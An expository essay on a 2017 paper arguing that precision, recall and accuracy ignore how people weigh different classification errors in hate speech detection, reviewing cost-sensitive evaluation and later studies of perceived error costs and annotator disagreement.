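# Olteanu, Talamadupula and Varshney on the limits of abstract metrics in hate speech detection

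## What do precision, recall and accuracy leave out?

In *The Limits of Abstract Evaluation Metrics* (2017), a two-page paper for the ACM Web Science conference, Alexandra Olteanu, Kartik Talamadupula and Kush Varshney of IBM Research criticized how computer scientists evaluate software that detects hate speech. The usual scores count all errors of one kind equally, but the three argued that the people who encounter those errors find some worse than others. A similar complaint, made in 2012 about machine learning as a whole, also concerned what the scores count.

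### Grading a classifier against human labels

A hate speech classifier is a program that labels posts as hateful or harmless. Most classifiers compute a number for each post, often an estimate of the probability that it is hateful, and flag the post when that number reaches a threshold. To test a classifier, researchers ask people to label a set of posts, run the program on the same posts and count how often its labels match the human ones, which they treat as correct. People often disagree over what is hateful, so researchers need a rule for choosing one label per post. Many take a majority vote; *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026), a study of hate speech classification with language models, set aside the 132 posts out of 1,000 on which two lay annotators differed.

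Suppose a test set holds 1,000 posts, 100 of them hateful. The classifier flags 100 posts and is right about 80 of them. Every post then falls into one of four cells:

| | Hateful posts (100) | Harmless posts (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (100) | 80 true positives | 20 false positives, or false alarms |
| Let through (900) | 20 false negatives, or misses | 880 true negatives |

The standard scores are ratios of these counts. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that match the human label: (80 + 880) / 1,000, or 0.96. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, 80 / 100. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags, also 80 / 100. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

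$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which comes to 0.80 here. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts, so a classifier cannot earn a good F1 on one of them alone. A program that flags all 1,000 posts has perfect recall, a precision of 0.10 and an F1 of only 0.18.

A program that flags nothing misses every hateful post but still has an accuracy of 0.90, because 900 of the 1,000 posts are harmless. A classifier that catches four in five hateful posts scores only 0.06 higher. For this reason, *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* treats precision and recall as the main results and accuracy as a descriptive extra. Accuracy is still widely used elsewhere. For *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers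 from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric for binary classifiers at two of them: ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and FAccT, which focuses on fairness and accountability.

Raising precision usually lowers recall, and vice versa. If the developer raises the threshold, the classifier flags fewer posts, which tends to mean fewer false alarms and more misses. Lowering it has the opposite effect. Reporting both numbers shows how a system balances the two kinds of error, but neither number depends on what any post says. If the classifier wrongly flagged a different harmless post in place of one of the 20 false alarms, every score above would stay the same, even if removing that post would be much worse.

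### How a good total hides a weak class

A well-known example is *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), in which Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues tried to separate hate speech from language that is merely offensive. They collected tweets containing terms from a list of hateful words, and at least three crowd workers labeled each tweet as hateful, offensive but not hateful, or neither. The workers had a written definition and were told to consider context as well as words. Majority votes gave 24,802 labeled tweets, of which about 5 percent were hateful and 76 percent offensive.

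Their best model, a logistic regression over words, short phrases and a few other features of the text, had an overall precision of 0.91, a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.90. On the hate class alone, precision was 0.44 and recall was 0.61. More than half of the tweets it marked as hate speech were something else, and it missed almost 40 percent of the real hate speech.

The gap arises mostly because offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones by roughly fifteen to one. The model mistook only about 5 percent of the offensive tweets for hate speech, but 5 percent of some 18,800 tweets is about 940 false alarms, more than the 750 or so hateful tweets it would correctly identify at a recall of 0.61. These errors barely affect the overall figures, because most of the tweets were offensive ones that the model handled well. The example shows how an average can conceal poor results on a small class,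 though detectors have changed a great deal since 2017, so the numbers are poor evidence of what software can do today.

Scores also depend on how they are averaged across classes. Zhang and Luo (2018), in *Hate Speech Detection*, complained that most studies in the field reported micro-averages, which pool the counts from all classes before computing a score. A macro-average is the mean of the scores for each class, so a rare class weighs as much as a common one. In the 1,000-post example, the program that flags nothing has a micro-averaged F1 of 0.90 but a macro-averaged F1 of 0.47, the mean of 0.95 on harmless posts and zero on hateful ones. In one earlier study that Zhang and Luo examined, the best F1 for detecting sexist messages was 47 percentage points below the micro-averaged figure for the whole dataset.

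Researchers can keep the standard metrics and report weak results alongside strong ones, as Davidson and colleagues did. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026), a survey that still lists accuracy, precision, recall and F1 as the standard measures, calls for results by class and by language because even macro-averages can hide errors in minority varieties of a language. The choice of test posts also affects the results, because a sample gathered by searching for slurs does not represent a platform's ordinary posts, and precision depends heavily on how rare hate speech is in the sample. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) responded by drawing a random sample from all tweets posted on September 21, 2022.

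### Wagstaff's complaint

With better reporting, a platform would know that its detector has a precision of 0.44 on hate speech, but not whether that is high enough to be useful. Kiri Wagstaff, a machine learning researcher at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had made this objection about machine learning as a whole five years earlier. In *Machine Learning that Matters*, Wagstaff (2012) called accuracy, F1 and similar scores "abstract" because they are designed to leave out the details of the problem, usually so that researchers can compare numbers across fields. An abstract metric, in this sense, is computed the same way for every task, regardless of what the task is about.

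Wagstaff compares two standard classification tasks. An accuracy of 80 percent might be enough for a botanist telling species of iris apart, but 99 percent might be too low for someone deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat. The scores have "the same range, but not the same meaning." Averaging accuracy over a dozen datasets, as many papers did, makes the problem worse, since a gain of two points may matter a great deal in one dataset and not at all in another. Tests of statistical significance do not help either, because a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance may still not matter to anyone.

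Wagstaff also found that, of 148 papers with experiments at ICML in 2011, only one interpreted its results in the context of the field that the data came from. Wagstaff wanted researchers to measure effects in the units of the problem, such as money saved or lives preserved, or at least to say what a given gain in accuracy would mean in that field. One system that met this standard detected oxygen deprivation in babies during birth. It could have caught half the cases early enough for doctors to intervene, with a false positive rate of 7.5 percent. Detecting half the cases could spare children brain damage, even though that rate would look low in a ranking of systems.

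The argument extends easily to precision and recall. In *Social Data* (2019), a long review of the pitfalls of social media research, Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues restated it using the example of 90 percent precision, which may be fine for finding cat pictures but unacceptable for identifying criminal activity for the police.

### The case for abstract metrics

Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, replied to Wagstaff's talk within days in a blog post, *Machine Learning as Engine Design* (2012). He compared the field to an engine laboratory, where engineers put an engine on a rig and measure its maximum power. They can't tell from this measurement how a family car with that engine will drive, but it is still informative, and nobody should fault the laboratory for not producing finished cars. ICML was a conference about methods, so it was unsurprising that 23 percent of its experimental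 papers used only simulated data or datasets from a standard archive.

Precision, recall and accuracy are also worth keeping for practical reasons. Sakai, in *Metrics, Statistics, Tests*, a lecture on evaluating search engines, values metrics as inexpensive tools for monitoring technical progress. Once a labeled test set exists, scoring another classifier on it takes almost no effort, and a second team can check the result. A study of harm to users takes months, and its findings may not apply to another platform. Precision and recall also give a company less room to favor its own product than it would have if it could choose its own weights for harm. And much research on hate speech includes too little ordinary measurement. Ofcom's *Evaluation in Online Safety*, a discussion paper from the British communications regulator, found that the performance of off-the-shelf hate speech classifiers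 is "under-assessed," which could weaken the studies that depend on them.

Wagstaff and Lawrence disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Wagstaff wanted measures of impact in addition to the traditional ones. Lawrence called a benchmark score indicative only, perhaps necessary but not sufficient, and remarked that gauging how a car drives "involves user tests." Wagstaff's argument is compatible with Lawrence's defense of the score as a first filter. It opposes only ending the evaluation there, as nearly everyone at ICML did in 2011.

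### Giving errors different weights

Part of the answer was already available when Wagstaff wrote. Cost-sensitive evaluation assigns one penalty to a false alarm and another to a miss, multiplies each by the number of such errors and adds the results. Take the classifier from the 1,000-post example and a more aggressive rival that flags 200 posts and catches 95 of the 100 hateful ones. A false alarm costs 1 point throughout:

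| Classifier | False alarms | Misses | Accuracy | F1 | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | If a miss costs 5 | If a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 100 posts | 20 | 20 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 40 | 120 | 220 |
| Flags 200 posts | 105 | 5 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 110 | 130 | 155 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 100 | 0.90 | 0 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |

Accuracy and F1 both favor the first classifier over the second, more aggressive one. The second is better only if a miss counts for more than about 5.7 false alarms. If the two errors count equally, it is worse than using no classifier.

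The weights should also govern how the classifier makes decisions. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the rule: choose whichever label has the lower expected cost, given the probability that the post is hateful. If correct decisions cost nothing, the classifier should flag a post when that probability reaches

$$p^* = \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm} + \text{cost of a miss}}.$$

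If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the classifier should flag a post when the probability that it is hateful exceeds 0.5. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/11, so the classifier should flag some posts that are probably harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

Accuracy gives false alarms and misses equal weight. Flores and colleagues give a false alarm the weight *c* and a miss the weight 1 − *c*, and write *R* for the average weighted error per decision. When *c* is one half, accuracy equals 1 − 2*R*. In the running example, *R* is 0.02 and accuracy is 0.96, as before. Anyone who ranks detectors by accuracy therefore treats deleting a harmless post as exactly as bad as leaving a hateful one up, usually without noticing.

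A single weight for each type of error is still crude, because errors of the same type can do different amounts of harm. Davidson and colleagues described a tweet whose writer demanded the deportation of Chinese people and the bulldozing of Chinatown, which their model failed to recognize as hateful. The model also classed as merely offensive a tweet that crowd workers had labeled as hate speech. That tweet used a curse word about curiosity, and the researchers suspected that the workers had mistaken curiosity for a person. Both tweets count equally as misses. Wrongly flagged tweets vary too. The model classed quoted rap lyrics as hate speech, and it marked as hateful or offensive a tweet in which a gay man welcomed the casting of an openly queer actor in a lead role. Removing the second of these would silence a member of a group that the filter is meant to protect.

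The theory allows for such differences. Elkan noted that costs need not be monetary and can vary from case to case. Approving a fraudulent card payment, for example, costs the bank the amount of that payment. Zadrozny and Elkan (2001) then treated both costs and probabilities as unknowns that a program has to estimate for each new case. A bank can make these estimates from past transactions, but no such records exist for the cost of leaving up the tweet about Chinatown. Someone has to judge that cost, and people may disagree. Flores and colleagues face the same problem in prostate cancer screening, where a missed tumor can kill and a false alarm can lead to needless treatment that leaves a man impotent. Patients weigh those outcomes differently, so any single cost ratio will conflict with some patients' preferences.

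## What did the 2017 paper argue and find?

Social media users disagree about how bad it is to delete a harmless post. In their 2017 paper, Olteanu and colleagues argued that the severity of an error depends on who is judging it as well as on what the classifier got wrong, so researchers should ask people how they judge errors.

### Real cost and perceived cost

The paper's abstract starts from Wagstaff's complaint about abstract metrics. Olteanu, Talamadupula and Varshney argued that such scores give little insight into how a classifier's decisions affect people or whether people consider those decisions correct.

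They distinguished the real cost of an error, which is the damage it does, from its perceived cost, which is how bad it seems to a person who sees it. Suppose a platform deletes a post in which a woman describes the insults that a stranger shouted at her. The real cost includes the support she doesn't get from friends who never read the post, and perhaps her decision to stop posting. The perceived cost is how bad the deletion seems to her, to a friend or to an uninvolved reader, and it may differ widely among them.

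According to the paper, earlier research had dealt with real costs but paid little attention to perceived ones. The first claim is clearly right, since researchers have applied cost-sensitive methods to medicine, hiring and credit, as Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) note in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, a study of how people perceive classification mistakes. The second needs a small qualification, because in 2015 Kay and colleagues had already published a survey tool for predicting how acceptable users would find a system's accuracy.

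Olteanu, Talamadupula and Varshney wanted researchers to supplement the usual scores with human-centered metrics, whose error weights come from asking people. The questions would cover the nature of the error and the user context, meaning the characteristics and circumstances of the person judging. In Elkan's theory, a cost could already vary from case to case. Here it also varies with the judge. If *c*(*e*, *u*) is the cost of error *e* in the eyes of user *u*, and *E* is the set of errors that a classifier made, its total cost for that user is

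$$C(u) = \sum_{e \in E} c(e, u).$$

If every false alarm counts as 1 point for every user and misses count as 0, this total is the number of false alarms. Precision is 1 minus that number divided by the number of flagged posts, so anyone who ranks classifiers by precision is in effect using those weights. Adding up errors this way also assumes that twenty errors are twenty times as bad as one, which may be wrong if all twenty affect the same small group.

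### Two classifiers with the same precision

An example with invented numbers shows what the extra term does. Classifiers A and B both run on the 1,000 posts from the earlier example, 100 of which are hateful. Each flags 100 posts, 80 of them correctly, so both have a precision of 0.80 and the same recall, F1 and accuracy. A's 20 false alarms are all insults about a sports team, while B's are all posts by people describing abuse they have received.

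One hypothetical user is a sports fan who has never been harassed and would miss the banter slightly more than the other posts. Another often writes about being harassed.

| User | Cost of wrongly flagging one sports insult | Cost of wrongly flagging one account of abuse | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports fan | 3 | 2 | 60 | 40 |
| Person who writes about harassment | 1 | 10 | 20 | 200 |

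The fan mildly prefers B, and the second user strongly prefers A. None of the standard scores could predict either preference.

Adding up the harm of errors in this way makes sense only if the numbers measure amounts. A survey with answers from "not bad" to "very bad" ranks errors, but it can't show whether one deletion is as bad as ten others. To address this problem, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023), in *How do you feel?*, used magnitude estimation when they asked crowd workers about decisions by a fictional platform, SocialNet. The technique comes from the study of the senses. People may answer with any number, but a sound that seems twice as loud should get a number twice as large. A participant who rated their agreement with one decision at 100 could give 125 to another that they agreed with more. Because people differ in the size of the numbers they use, the researchers divided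 each person's ratings by that person's largest and multiplied by 100.

Lammerts and colleagues then combined the ratings into a total value for each classifier. That total is cruder than *C*(*u*) because it uses one value for all false alarms and another for all misses, regardless of the post or who judges it. The full 2017 proposal would need many more answers. With five kinds of error and four groups of users, a researcher would have to estimate twenty average values.

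### What happened when precision was fixed

The paper's evidence came from hate speech on social media. According to the abstract, people's perception of how correct the output was varied with the type of error and the characteristics of the users, even when precision stayed the same. If people judge outputs with the same share of wrong flags differently, that share cannot explain the difference. One clear case of this is enough to refute the idea that precision determines how good a classifier seems.

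A single case can't show how much this matters in practice. Two years later, in *Social Data*, Olteanu and colleagues gave the result one sentence, writing that users' perceptions of output quality "may vary based on various user characteristics" when a metric such as precision is fixed. That sentence doesn't mention the nature of the errors. Neither it nor the 2017 abstract gives the number of participants, the posts they judged or the size of the differences, so a platform can't tell from them whether a survey of its users would be worth the expense.

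Whether users see an error is also separate from how serious they think it is. A user who thinks that insults about a sports team are hate speech would find no mistakes in classifier A's flags and judge its precision to be 1. Another user might accept that the insults are harmless, count all 20 flags as errors and consider them trivial. Both would think well of A, but only the second would have judged an error to be minor. Papenmeier and colleagues make the same distinction when they list the consequences of a mistake and the plausibility of a label to a human as separate things that standard scores leave out. If the participants in 2017 differed mainly over what counts as hateful, the result is better evidence for changing how researchers label posts than for weighting errors by how serious they are.

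*Social Data* places the finding among wider doubts about whether metrics measure what researchers want to know. For instance, researchers often use the number of posts about a topic to measure public interest in it, but what people write about may differ from what they read. Precision also depends on how it is calculated. A researcher can pool all the flagged posts, which gives the most active users the most weight, or compute precision for each user and then average. Suppose a classifier flags 80 hateful posts from one account and one harmless post from each of 20 other people. The pooled precision is 0.80, but the average across the 21 users is below 0.05, because precision is 1 for the first account and 0 for each of the others.

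### Objections to asking people

Precision does not count misses, so classifiers with the same precision can miss very different numbers of hateful posts. A very cautious classifier might flag only 10 of the 1,000 posts, 8 of them correctly. Its precision is also 0.80, but it misses 92 hateful posts, whereas A and B each miss 20. If its two false alarms are accounts of abuse, its penalty from the person who writes about harassment is 20 points, a tenth of B's total. If that person also adds 5 points for every miss, B has the lower total, with 300 points against 480 for the cautious classifier. This is a reason to test more than precision, but it hardly weakens the proposal itself, because people can assign penalties to misses too. Lammerts and colleagues had people do this by showing them hateful posts that SocialNet had failed to identify.

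More troublingly, people can misjudge how much harm an error does. A reader who doesn't recognize a coded slur will see nothing wrong with leaving it up. When a platform removes a harmless post, often only its author notices. People also tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic, so one shocking error may outweigh many less memorable ones.

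The 2017 paper treats perceived cost as separate from real cost, to be measured alongside it. Perceptions also have effects of their own. Papenmeier and colleagues cite research in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it did better than human forecasters overall. A platform therefore needs users' opinions to know whether they will tolerate its filter. To find out whether the filter protects anyone, it would need other evidence, such as whether the people under attack stay on the platform.

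The answers also depend on who takes the survey. Lammerts and colleagues recruited adults who were fluent in English, used social media at least once a month and had a good record on the recruitment site. These criteria are sensible for a general survey, but they don't guarantee that it will include people targeted by hate speech. Their absence could matter a good deal. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way about 85 percent of the comments they rated, and personal experience of harassment was one influence on what they considered toxic.

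In principle the proposal can handle this, because user context is half of it. A researcher who follows it has to record who is answering, and can deliberately recruit members of targeted groups. But those people would then have to read hateful posts about themselves to say how bad it is to leave them up. Sorting errors by their nature is not straightforward either. Even when all participants in the 2021 study agreed that a comment was toxic, they disagreed about whether it was, for example, a threat or an insult.

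Averaging can obscure a minority's answers even when the sample includes everyone. With one sports fan and one person who writes about harassment, the mean cost is 40 for A and 120 for B. With nine fans for each such person, the two classifiers tie at 56. With nineteen, B has the lower mean cost, at 48 against 58, even though it silences people who are describing abuse. Dividing each person's ratings by their largest makes this worse. The fan's 3 and the other user's 10 both become 100, and B then has the lower mean with only three fans for each such user. Without some such adjustment, however, people who write down large numbers would dominate the result.

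Olteanu and colleagues warned in *Social Data* that aggregating metrics across individuals can hide deeper inequities. Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2020) argued similarly in *Modeling Annotator Perspective and Polarized Opinions to Improve Hate Speech Detection* that merging annotators' judgments into one label eliminates the minority's views. Their method automatically groups annotators, aiming to put people of similar ethnicity, social background or culture together. Researchers could treat elicited costs the same way and publish a total for each group, which would be 60 and 40 for the fans and 20 and 200 for the people who write about harassment. Whoever chooses between A and B would then have to decide how much weight to give the 200.

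## Do people judge classifiers with equal scores differently?

Several experiments suggest they do. People's opinion of a classifier depends on the consequences of its mistakes and on whether people notice them, and people often disagree about which decisions are mistakes. But much of the evidence comes from experiments with burglar alarms and laptop descriptions rather than hate speech, and little of it compares one kind of false positive with another.

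### Weighing misses against false alarms

Two years before the IBM paper, Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015), in *How Good is 85%?*, asked people how accurate a system would have to be for them to accept it. Participants read about an imaginary product, such as a monitor that tracks the electricity use of each household appliance, and then about its record. In one case, the monitor recognized 8 of the 10 times that the dryer ran, and it twice reported the dryer when another appliance was on. There were sixteen such records, combining four levels of precision with four levels of recall. Participants rated each on a seven-point scale, and the researchers used the answers to estimate how people weighed precision (*P*) against recall (*R*). The formula that fitted best was

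$$P^{\alpha} \times R^{1-\alpha},$$

where α is 0 for people who care only about recall and 1 for people who care only about precision.

Of the 50 participants, 24 considered two versions of a home alarm. When it detects a stranger, one version texts the owner and the other calls the police. The estimate of α was 0.42 for the text message and 0.53 for the police call. Suppose one classifier has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, and another has the reverse. Both have an F1 of 0.72. With α at 0.42, the second classifier scores higher, at 0.76 against 0.71. With α at 0.53, the first scores slightly higher, at 0.74 against 0.73. The difference between the two estimates was statistically credible, although the data can't rule out that people weigh precision and recall equally when the alarm calls the police. Both versions use the same software to recognize strangers, so how bad people consider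 a false alarm must depend partly on what the alarm does next.

People's answers about imaginary products may be a poor guide to how they judge real ones. In a second survey, 22 people rated rain forecasts they already used, then the same forecasts with invented levels of accuracy. They were more lenient toward the real forecasts, and less sensitive to differences in accuracy, than their hypothetical answers implied. The model's predictions of the real ratings were off by 0.93 points on average, only slightly better than the 1.09 points from guessing the median rating every time. The tool therefore seems worse at predicting whether people will accept a product than at showing which kind of error they mind more.

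Moderators at German newspapers are in a similar position to the homeowner who gets a text. They review every reader comment anyway, so a false alarm costs them little, and they want as few misses as possible. For this reason Weber, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Guardians*, used the F2 score, which favors recall, when they tested hate speech detectors on 1,592 of these comments:

$$F_2 = \frac{5\,TP}{5\,TP + 4\,FN + FP}.$$

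Here *TP*, *FN* and *FP* are the numbers of true positives, misses and false alarms. Of the two classifiers that tie on F1, the high-recall one has an F2 score of 0.82 and the other has 0.64. The choice of score also changed a ranking in the study. GPT-4o, a 2024 language model from OpenAI, had a slightly higher F1 with no sample comments in its instructions (0.59 against 0.58), but a higher F2 with one sample comment (0.68 against 0.64).

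F2 suits these moderators better than F1, but its four-to-one weighting is a convention rather than a number they supplied. It also weights all false alarms equally. The two hypothetical classifiers each wrongly flag 20 posts, sports insults in one case and accounts of abuse in the other, and both have an F2 of 0.80.

Lammerts and colleagues asked social media users for the weights directly. In their main survey, 68 people used magnitude estimation, in which they could answer with any positive number, and another 68 used a scale from 1 to 100. Each person judged how the fictional platform SocialNet had handled 40 tweets, with eight tweets for each type of decision. They said whether the tweet was hateful, whether they agreed with the decision and how strongly. Disagreement counted as a negative number. The researchers took the median rating for each tweet and averaged the medians within each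 type:

| SocialNet's decision | Magnitude estimation | Scale from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a hateful tweet | 18.15 | 77.00 |
| Lets a harmless tweet through | 36.32 | 86.31 |
| Flags a harmless tweet (false alarm) | −16.69 | −51.00 |
| Lets a hateful tweet through (miss) | −28.08 | −62.43 |
| Leaves the tweet to a moderator | −4.82 | −16.37 |

Participants rated misses as worse than false alarms on both scales, by a factor of about 1.7 on the first and 1.2 on the second. Lammerts and colleagues concluded the opposite, contradicting their own figures. They wrote that users would rather put up with hate speech than see an innocent person punished, and compared this to the legal principle that it is better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer.

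Neither ratio would change the ranking in the earlier 1,000-post example, where the more aggressive classifier is better only if a miss is more than 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratios also may not apply to platforms that delete posts. SocialNet only moved flagged posts further down the feed, because the researchers had dropped deletion after a pilot study in case it was too controversial. A false alarm would presumably have seemed worse if it removed the post.

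The choice of tweets matters too. One of the misses was a tweet about wanting to rape a woman, while one of the false alarms was a complaint about an immigration meeting in Ottawa. If the false alarms had been accounts of abuse, the gap might have narrowed or reversed. Averages for each type of decision can't show how much the particular tweets affected the gap.

### When to leave a decision to a person

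The ratings can also guide a platform in deciding which posts to pass to a human moderator. Elkan's rule of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost applies here too. If the classifier is right about a post with probability *p*, the platform should hand the post over when

$$p < \frac{V_{\text{wait}} - V_{\text{wrong}}}{V_{\text{right}} - V_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

With the values from magnitude estimation, the threshold is 0.34 for posts the classifier would flag and 0.36 for posts it would let through. A classifier that picks the more likely of two labels always has a confidence of at least 0.5 in its choice, so it would never send a post to human review. Lammerts and colleagues tested three detectors on two sets of tweets, and in five of the six combinations the total value was highest with no human review.

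The researchers found this result unsatisfactory because they thought preventing harm mattered more than giving credit for correct decisions. When they set the value of correct decisions to zero, the formula's thresholds rose to 0.71 and 0.83. On tweets from the same source as the training data, the detectors then did best by passing between 20 and 32 percent of posts to moderators. On tweets from another source, where the detectors were often confident and wrong, the figure was at least 98 percent. The moderators' workload went from almost nothing to almost everything because the researchers overruled part of what users had told them, for reasons that may be good but did not come from the survey.

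The exercise shows that detectors with equal accuracy can have different total values. On the familiar tweets, with no credit for correct decisions, two detectors with an accuracy of 0.853 had total values of 5,172 and 4,325. A third, with an accuracy of 0.845, beat both with 5,460. These totals depend partly on how well each detector's confidence identified its mistakes, so they don't measure only which errors people dislike.

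### Mistakes that people overlook

Papenmeier and colleagues came closer to the 2017 comparison by keeping the number of errors fixed and changing where they occurred. They used sentences in which people described a laptop or a jacket they wanted to buy. In a preliminary test, 54 crowd workers guessed which product each sentence was about. The researchers called a sentence easy if everyone guessed correctly, difficult if 70 to 80 percent did, and impossible if the guesses were split about evenly. "I am going to buy a new cheap one," for example, was about a laptop.

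In the main experiment, 225 people each saw 30 sentences with labels from one of five fictional classifiers. They accepted or rejected every label and then estimated how many had been correct; this estimate is the perceived accuracy. Three of the classifiers labeled the same mixture of 10 easy, 10 difficult and 10 impossible sentences, and each made eight mistakes, all on sentences of one kind. The other two classifiers made no mistakes.

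| Classifier | Actual accuracy | Share of labels that participants accepted | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight mistakes on easy sentences | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Eight mistakes on difficult sentences | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Eight mistakes on impossible sentences | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| No mistakes, mixed sentences | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| No mistakes, easy sentences only | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

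The differences in perceived accuracy among the first three were all statistically significant. Their precision was also nearly equal, between 0.69 and 0.71, so precision could not have predicted people's ranking. Participants also rated the classifiers' performance on a seven-point scale. These ratings differed less, averaging 5.29, 5.49 and 5.87, and the first two were not significantly different.

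The main reason seems to be that people missed mistakes rather than forgave them. In the third condition, eight of the ten labels on the impossible sentences were wrong, yet participants accepted 67 percent of them. Some said they had answered yes whenever they were unsure. The experiment therefore provides a good deal of evidence about whether people notice errors, but very little about how serious they think the errors are.

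It also shows a danger in using perceived accuracy as a target. On the same mixture, the classifier that made eight mistakes on impossible sentences seemed almost as good as the one that made none. A developer could improve a product's reputation by shifting its errors to cases that users can't check. Papenmeier and colleagues proposed giving each item a "perception weight" based on how much a mistake on it lowers perceived accuracy, but they warned that optimizing a classifier for this measure could lead people to trust it too much.

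The results may not transfer directly to hate speech, where people often dispute the label. In the study, every sentence had a correct label, because the researchers knew whether its writer had been asked to describe a laptop or a jacket. Mislabeling a sentence also harmed nobody.

### Disagreement over what counts as a mistake

The 2017 paper also claimed that perceptions depend on users' characteristics. Lammerts and colleagues looked for such differences by comparing participants' magnitude estimation ratings by sex, student status, continent, nationality, language and ethnicity. Ratings of false alarms differed by nationality, language and ethnicity, and ratings of correct flags differed by student status. Ratings of misses did not differ significantly by any of the six characteristics.

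This is weak support. Six characteristics and five types of decision make 30 comparisons, so one or two would probably fall below the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. Also, 68 people are too few to divide into many groups, and the published figures don't show which groups minded false alarms more. In *Value-Sensitive Rejection of Machine Learning Predictions for Hate Speech Detection*, the master's thesis behind the study, Lammerts (2022) reported no demographic differences for most types of decision.

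A much larger survey, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, gives stronger evidence that users differ, although it asked whether comments were toxic, not how serious an error would be. Its 17,280 participants in the United States each rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit or 4chan, and each of the 107,620 comments received five ratings. With other characteristics held constant, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content as for those who had not. If a participant outside the LGBTQ+ group had a 25 percent chance of calling a comment toxic, an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ participant would have a chance of about 35 percent. People who had only witnessed toxic content were less likely to call a comment toxic than those who had not, perhaps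 because they had become used to it. The largest difference was by religion, with odds 1.84 times as high for people who considered it very important as for those who considered it unimportant.

People can also recognize a comment as toxic without wanting a platform to act on it. Thirty percent of participants would not have removed any of the comments they saw. A tenth of this group had rated at least one comment as extremely toxic, so they did not consider leaving it up a mistake.

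The researchers then tested whether a classifier could adapt to such differences. They used Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores each comment's toxicity from 0 to 1. For each participant, they chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score for predicting which comments that person did not want to see. Average accuracy was 0.68 with personal thresholds and 0.37 with a single threshold chosen the same way for everyone. Thresholds for demographic groups helped much less. The best result, for age groups, was 0.44, and separate thresholds by LGBTQ+ status brought no improvement despite the difference in ratings.

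The gain from personal thresholds is probably smaller than it looks from these numbers. The study describes fitting each threshold to a person's ratings but doesn't mention testing it on new comments, and a threshold fitted to 20 ratings can match quirks in those ratings. Anyone who wanted to remove nothing got a threshold of 1, which makes it easy for the classifier to match their choices. The researchers also deliberately chose many comments that people were likely to disagree about. Still, the poor results for groups are a reason to doubt that a few demographic questions can measure user context.

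Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, took a different approach and changed the test instead of the classifier. They compared the classifier with each rater's own opinion, not with the majority label, after correcting for careless or inconsistent answers. To estimate how often people gave an answer that was not their usual one, they looked at cases in which the same person had judged the same comment twice. If people depart from their usual answer with probability *p*, two of their answers will differ with probability

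$$r = 2p(1-p), \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}.$$

In a collection of 1.8 million comments from Jigsaw, raters contradicted themselves 29 percent of the time on comments where opinion was split about 60 to 40, so *p* is about 0.18. If a share *q* of the ratings call a comment toxic, the corrected share is (*q* − *p*) / (1 − 2*p*). For a comment that 60 percent of ratings call toxic, this gives about 65 percent. The researchers drew ten labels for each comment in these corrected proportions and scored the classifier against all of them. A classifier must give one answer per comment, so even its best answer for this one contradicts about a third of the raters.

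They reported the effect mainly in ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking scores 1. The headline fall from 0.95 to 0.73 compares two different classifiers. The best published model scored 0.95 on the ordinary test, while an imaginary classifier that always knew the majority label would score 0.73 after the correction. One real model fell from 0.97 to 0.73. Its precision barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.51, but its recall dropped from 0.83 to 0.50. Recall probably dropped because some raters object to comments that the majority considers harmless, and each of those objections now counts as a miss. The 2017 paper held precision constant, and precision alone would have shown almost none of this disagreement.

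The exact ceiling is uncertain. It rose from 0.73 to 0.81 when Gordon and colleagues estimated inconsistency from patterns across raters instead of repeated answers. They also checked the correction on comments that the same person had rated at least three times, where that person's usual answer was clearer. The correction moved the ROC AUC about a third of the way toward the value based on those usual answers. The problem is much greater for toxicity than for some standard tasks. On the meanings of ambiguous words, a classifier that always predicted the majority label would still agree with 99.7 percent of corrected opinions.

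The correction counts how many people disagree with a decision, but not how much they mind. A reader who finds a comment slightly rude affects the score as much as one who feels threatened by it. Gordon and colleagues suggested that future work could weight errors by how much they matter to each annotator, which is close to what Olteanu, Talamadupula and Varshney had proposed four years earlier.

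## How much of the later criticism of benchmarks did the paper anticipate?

Olteanu, Talamadupula and Varshney closely anticipated the later criticism that standard scores give equal weight to very different errors. Their argument is less relevant to the later criticisms that researchers test classifiers on the wrong posts and that a benchmark can measure the wrong concept.

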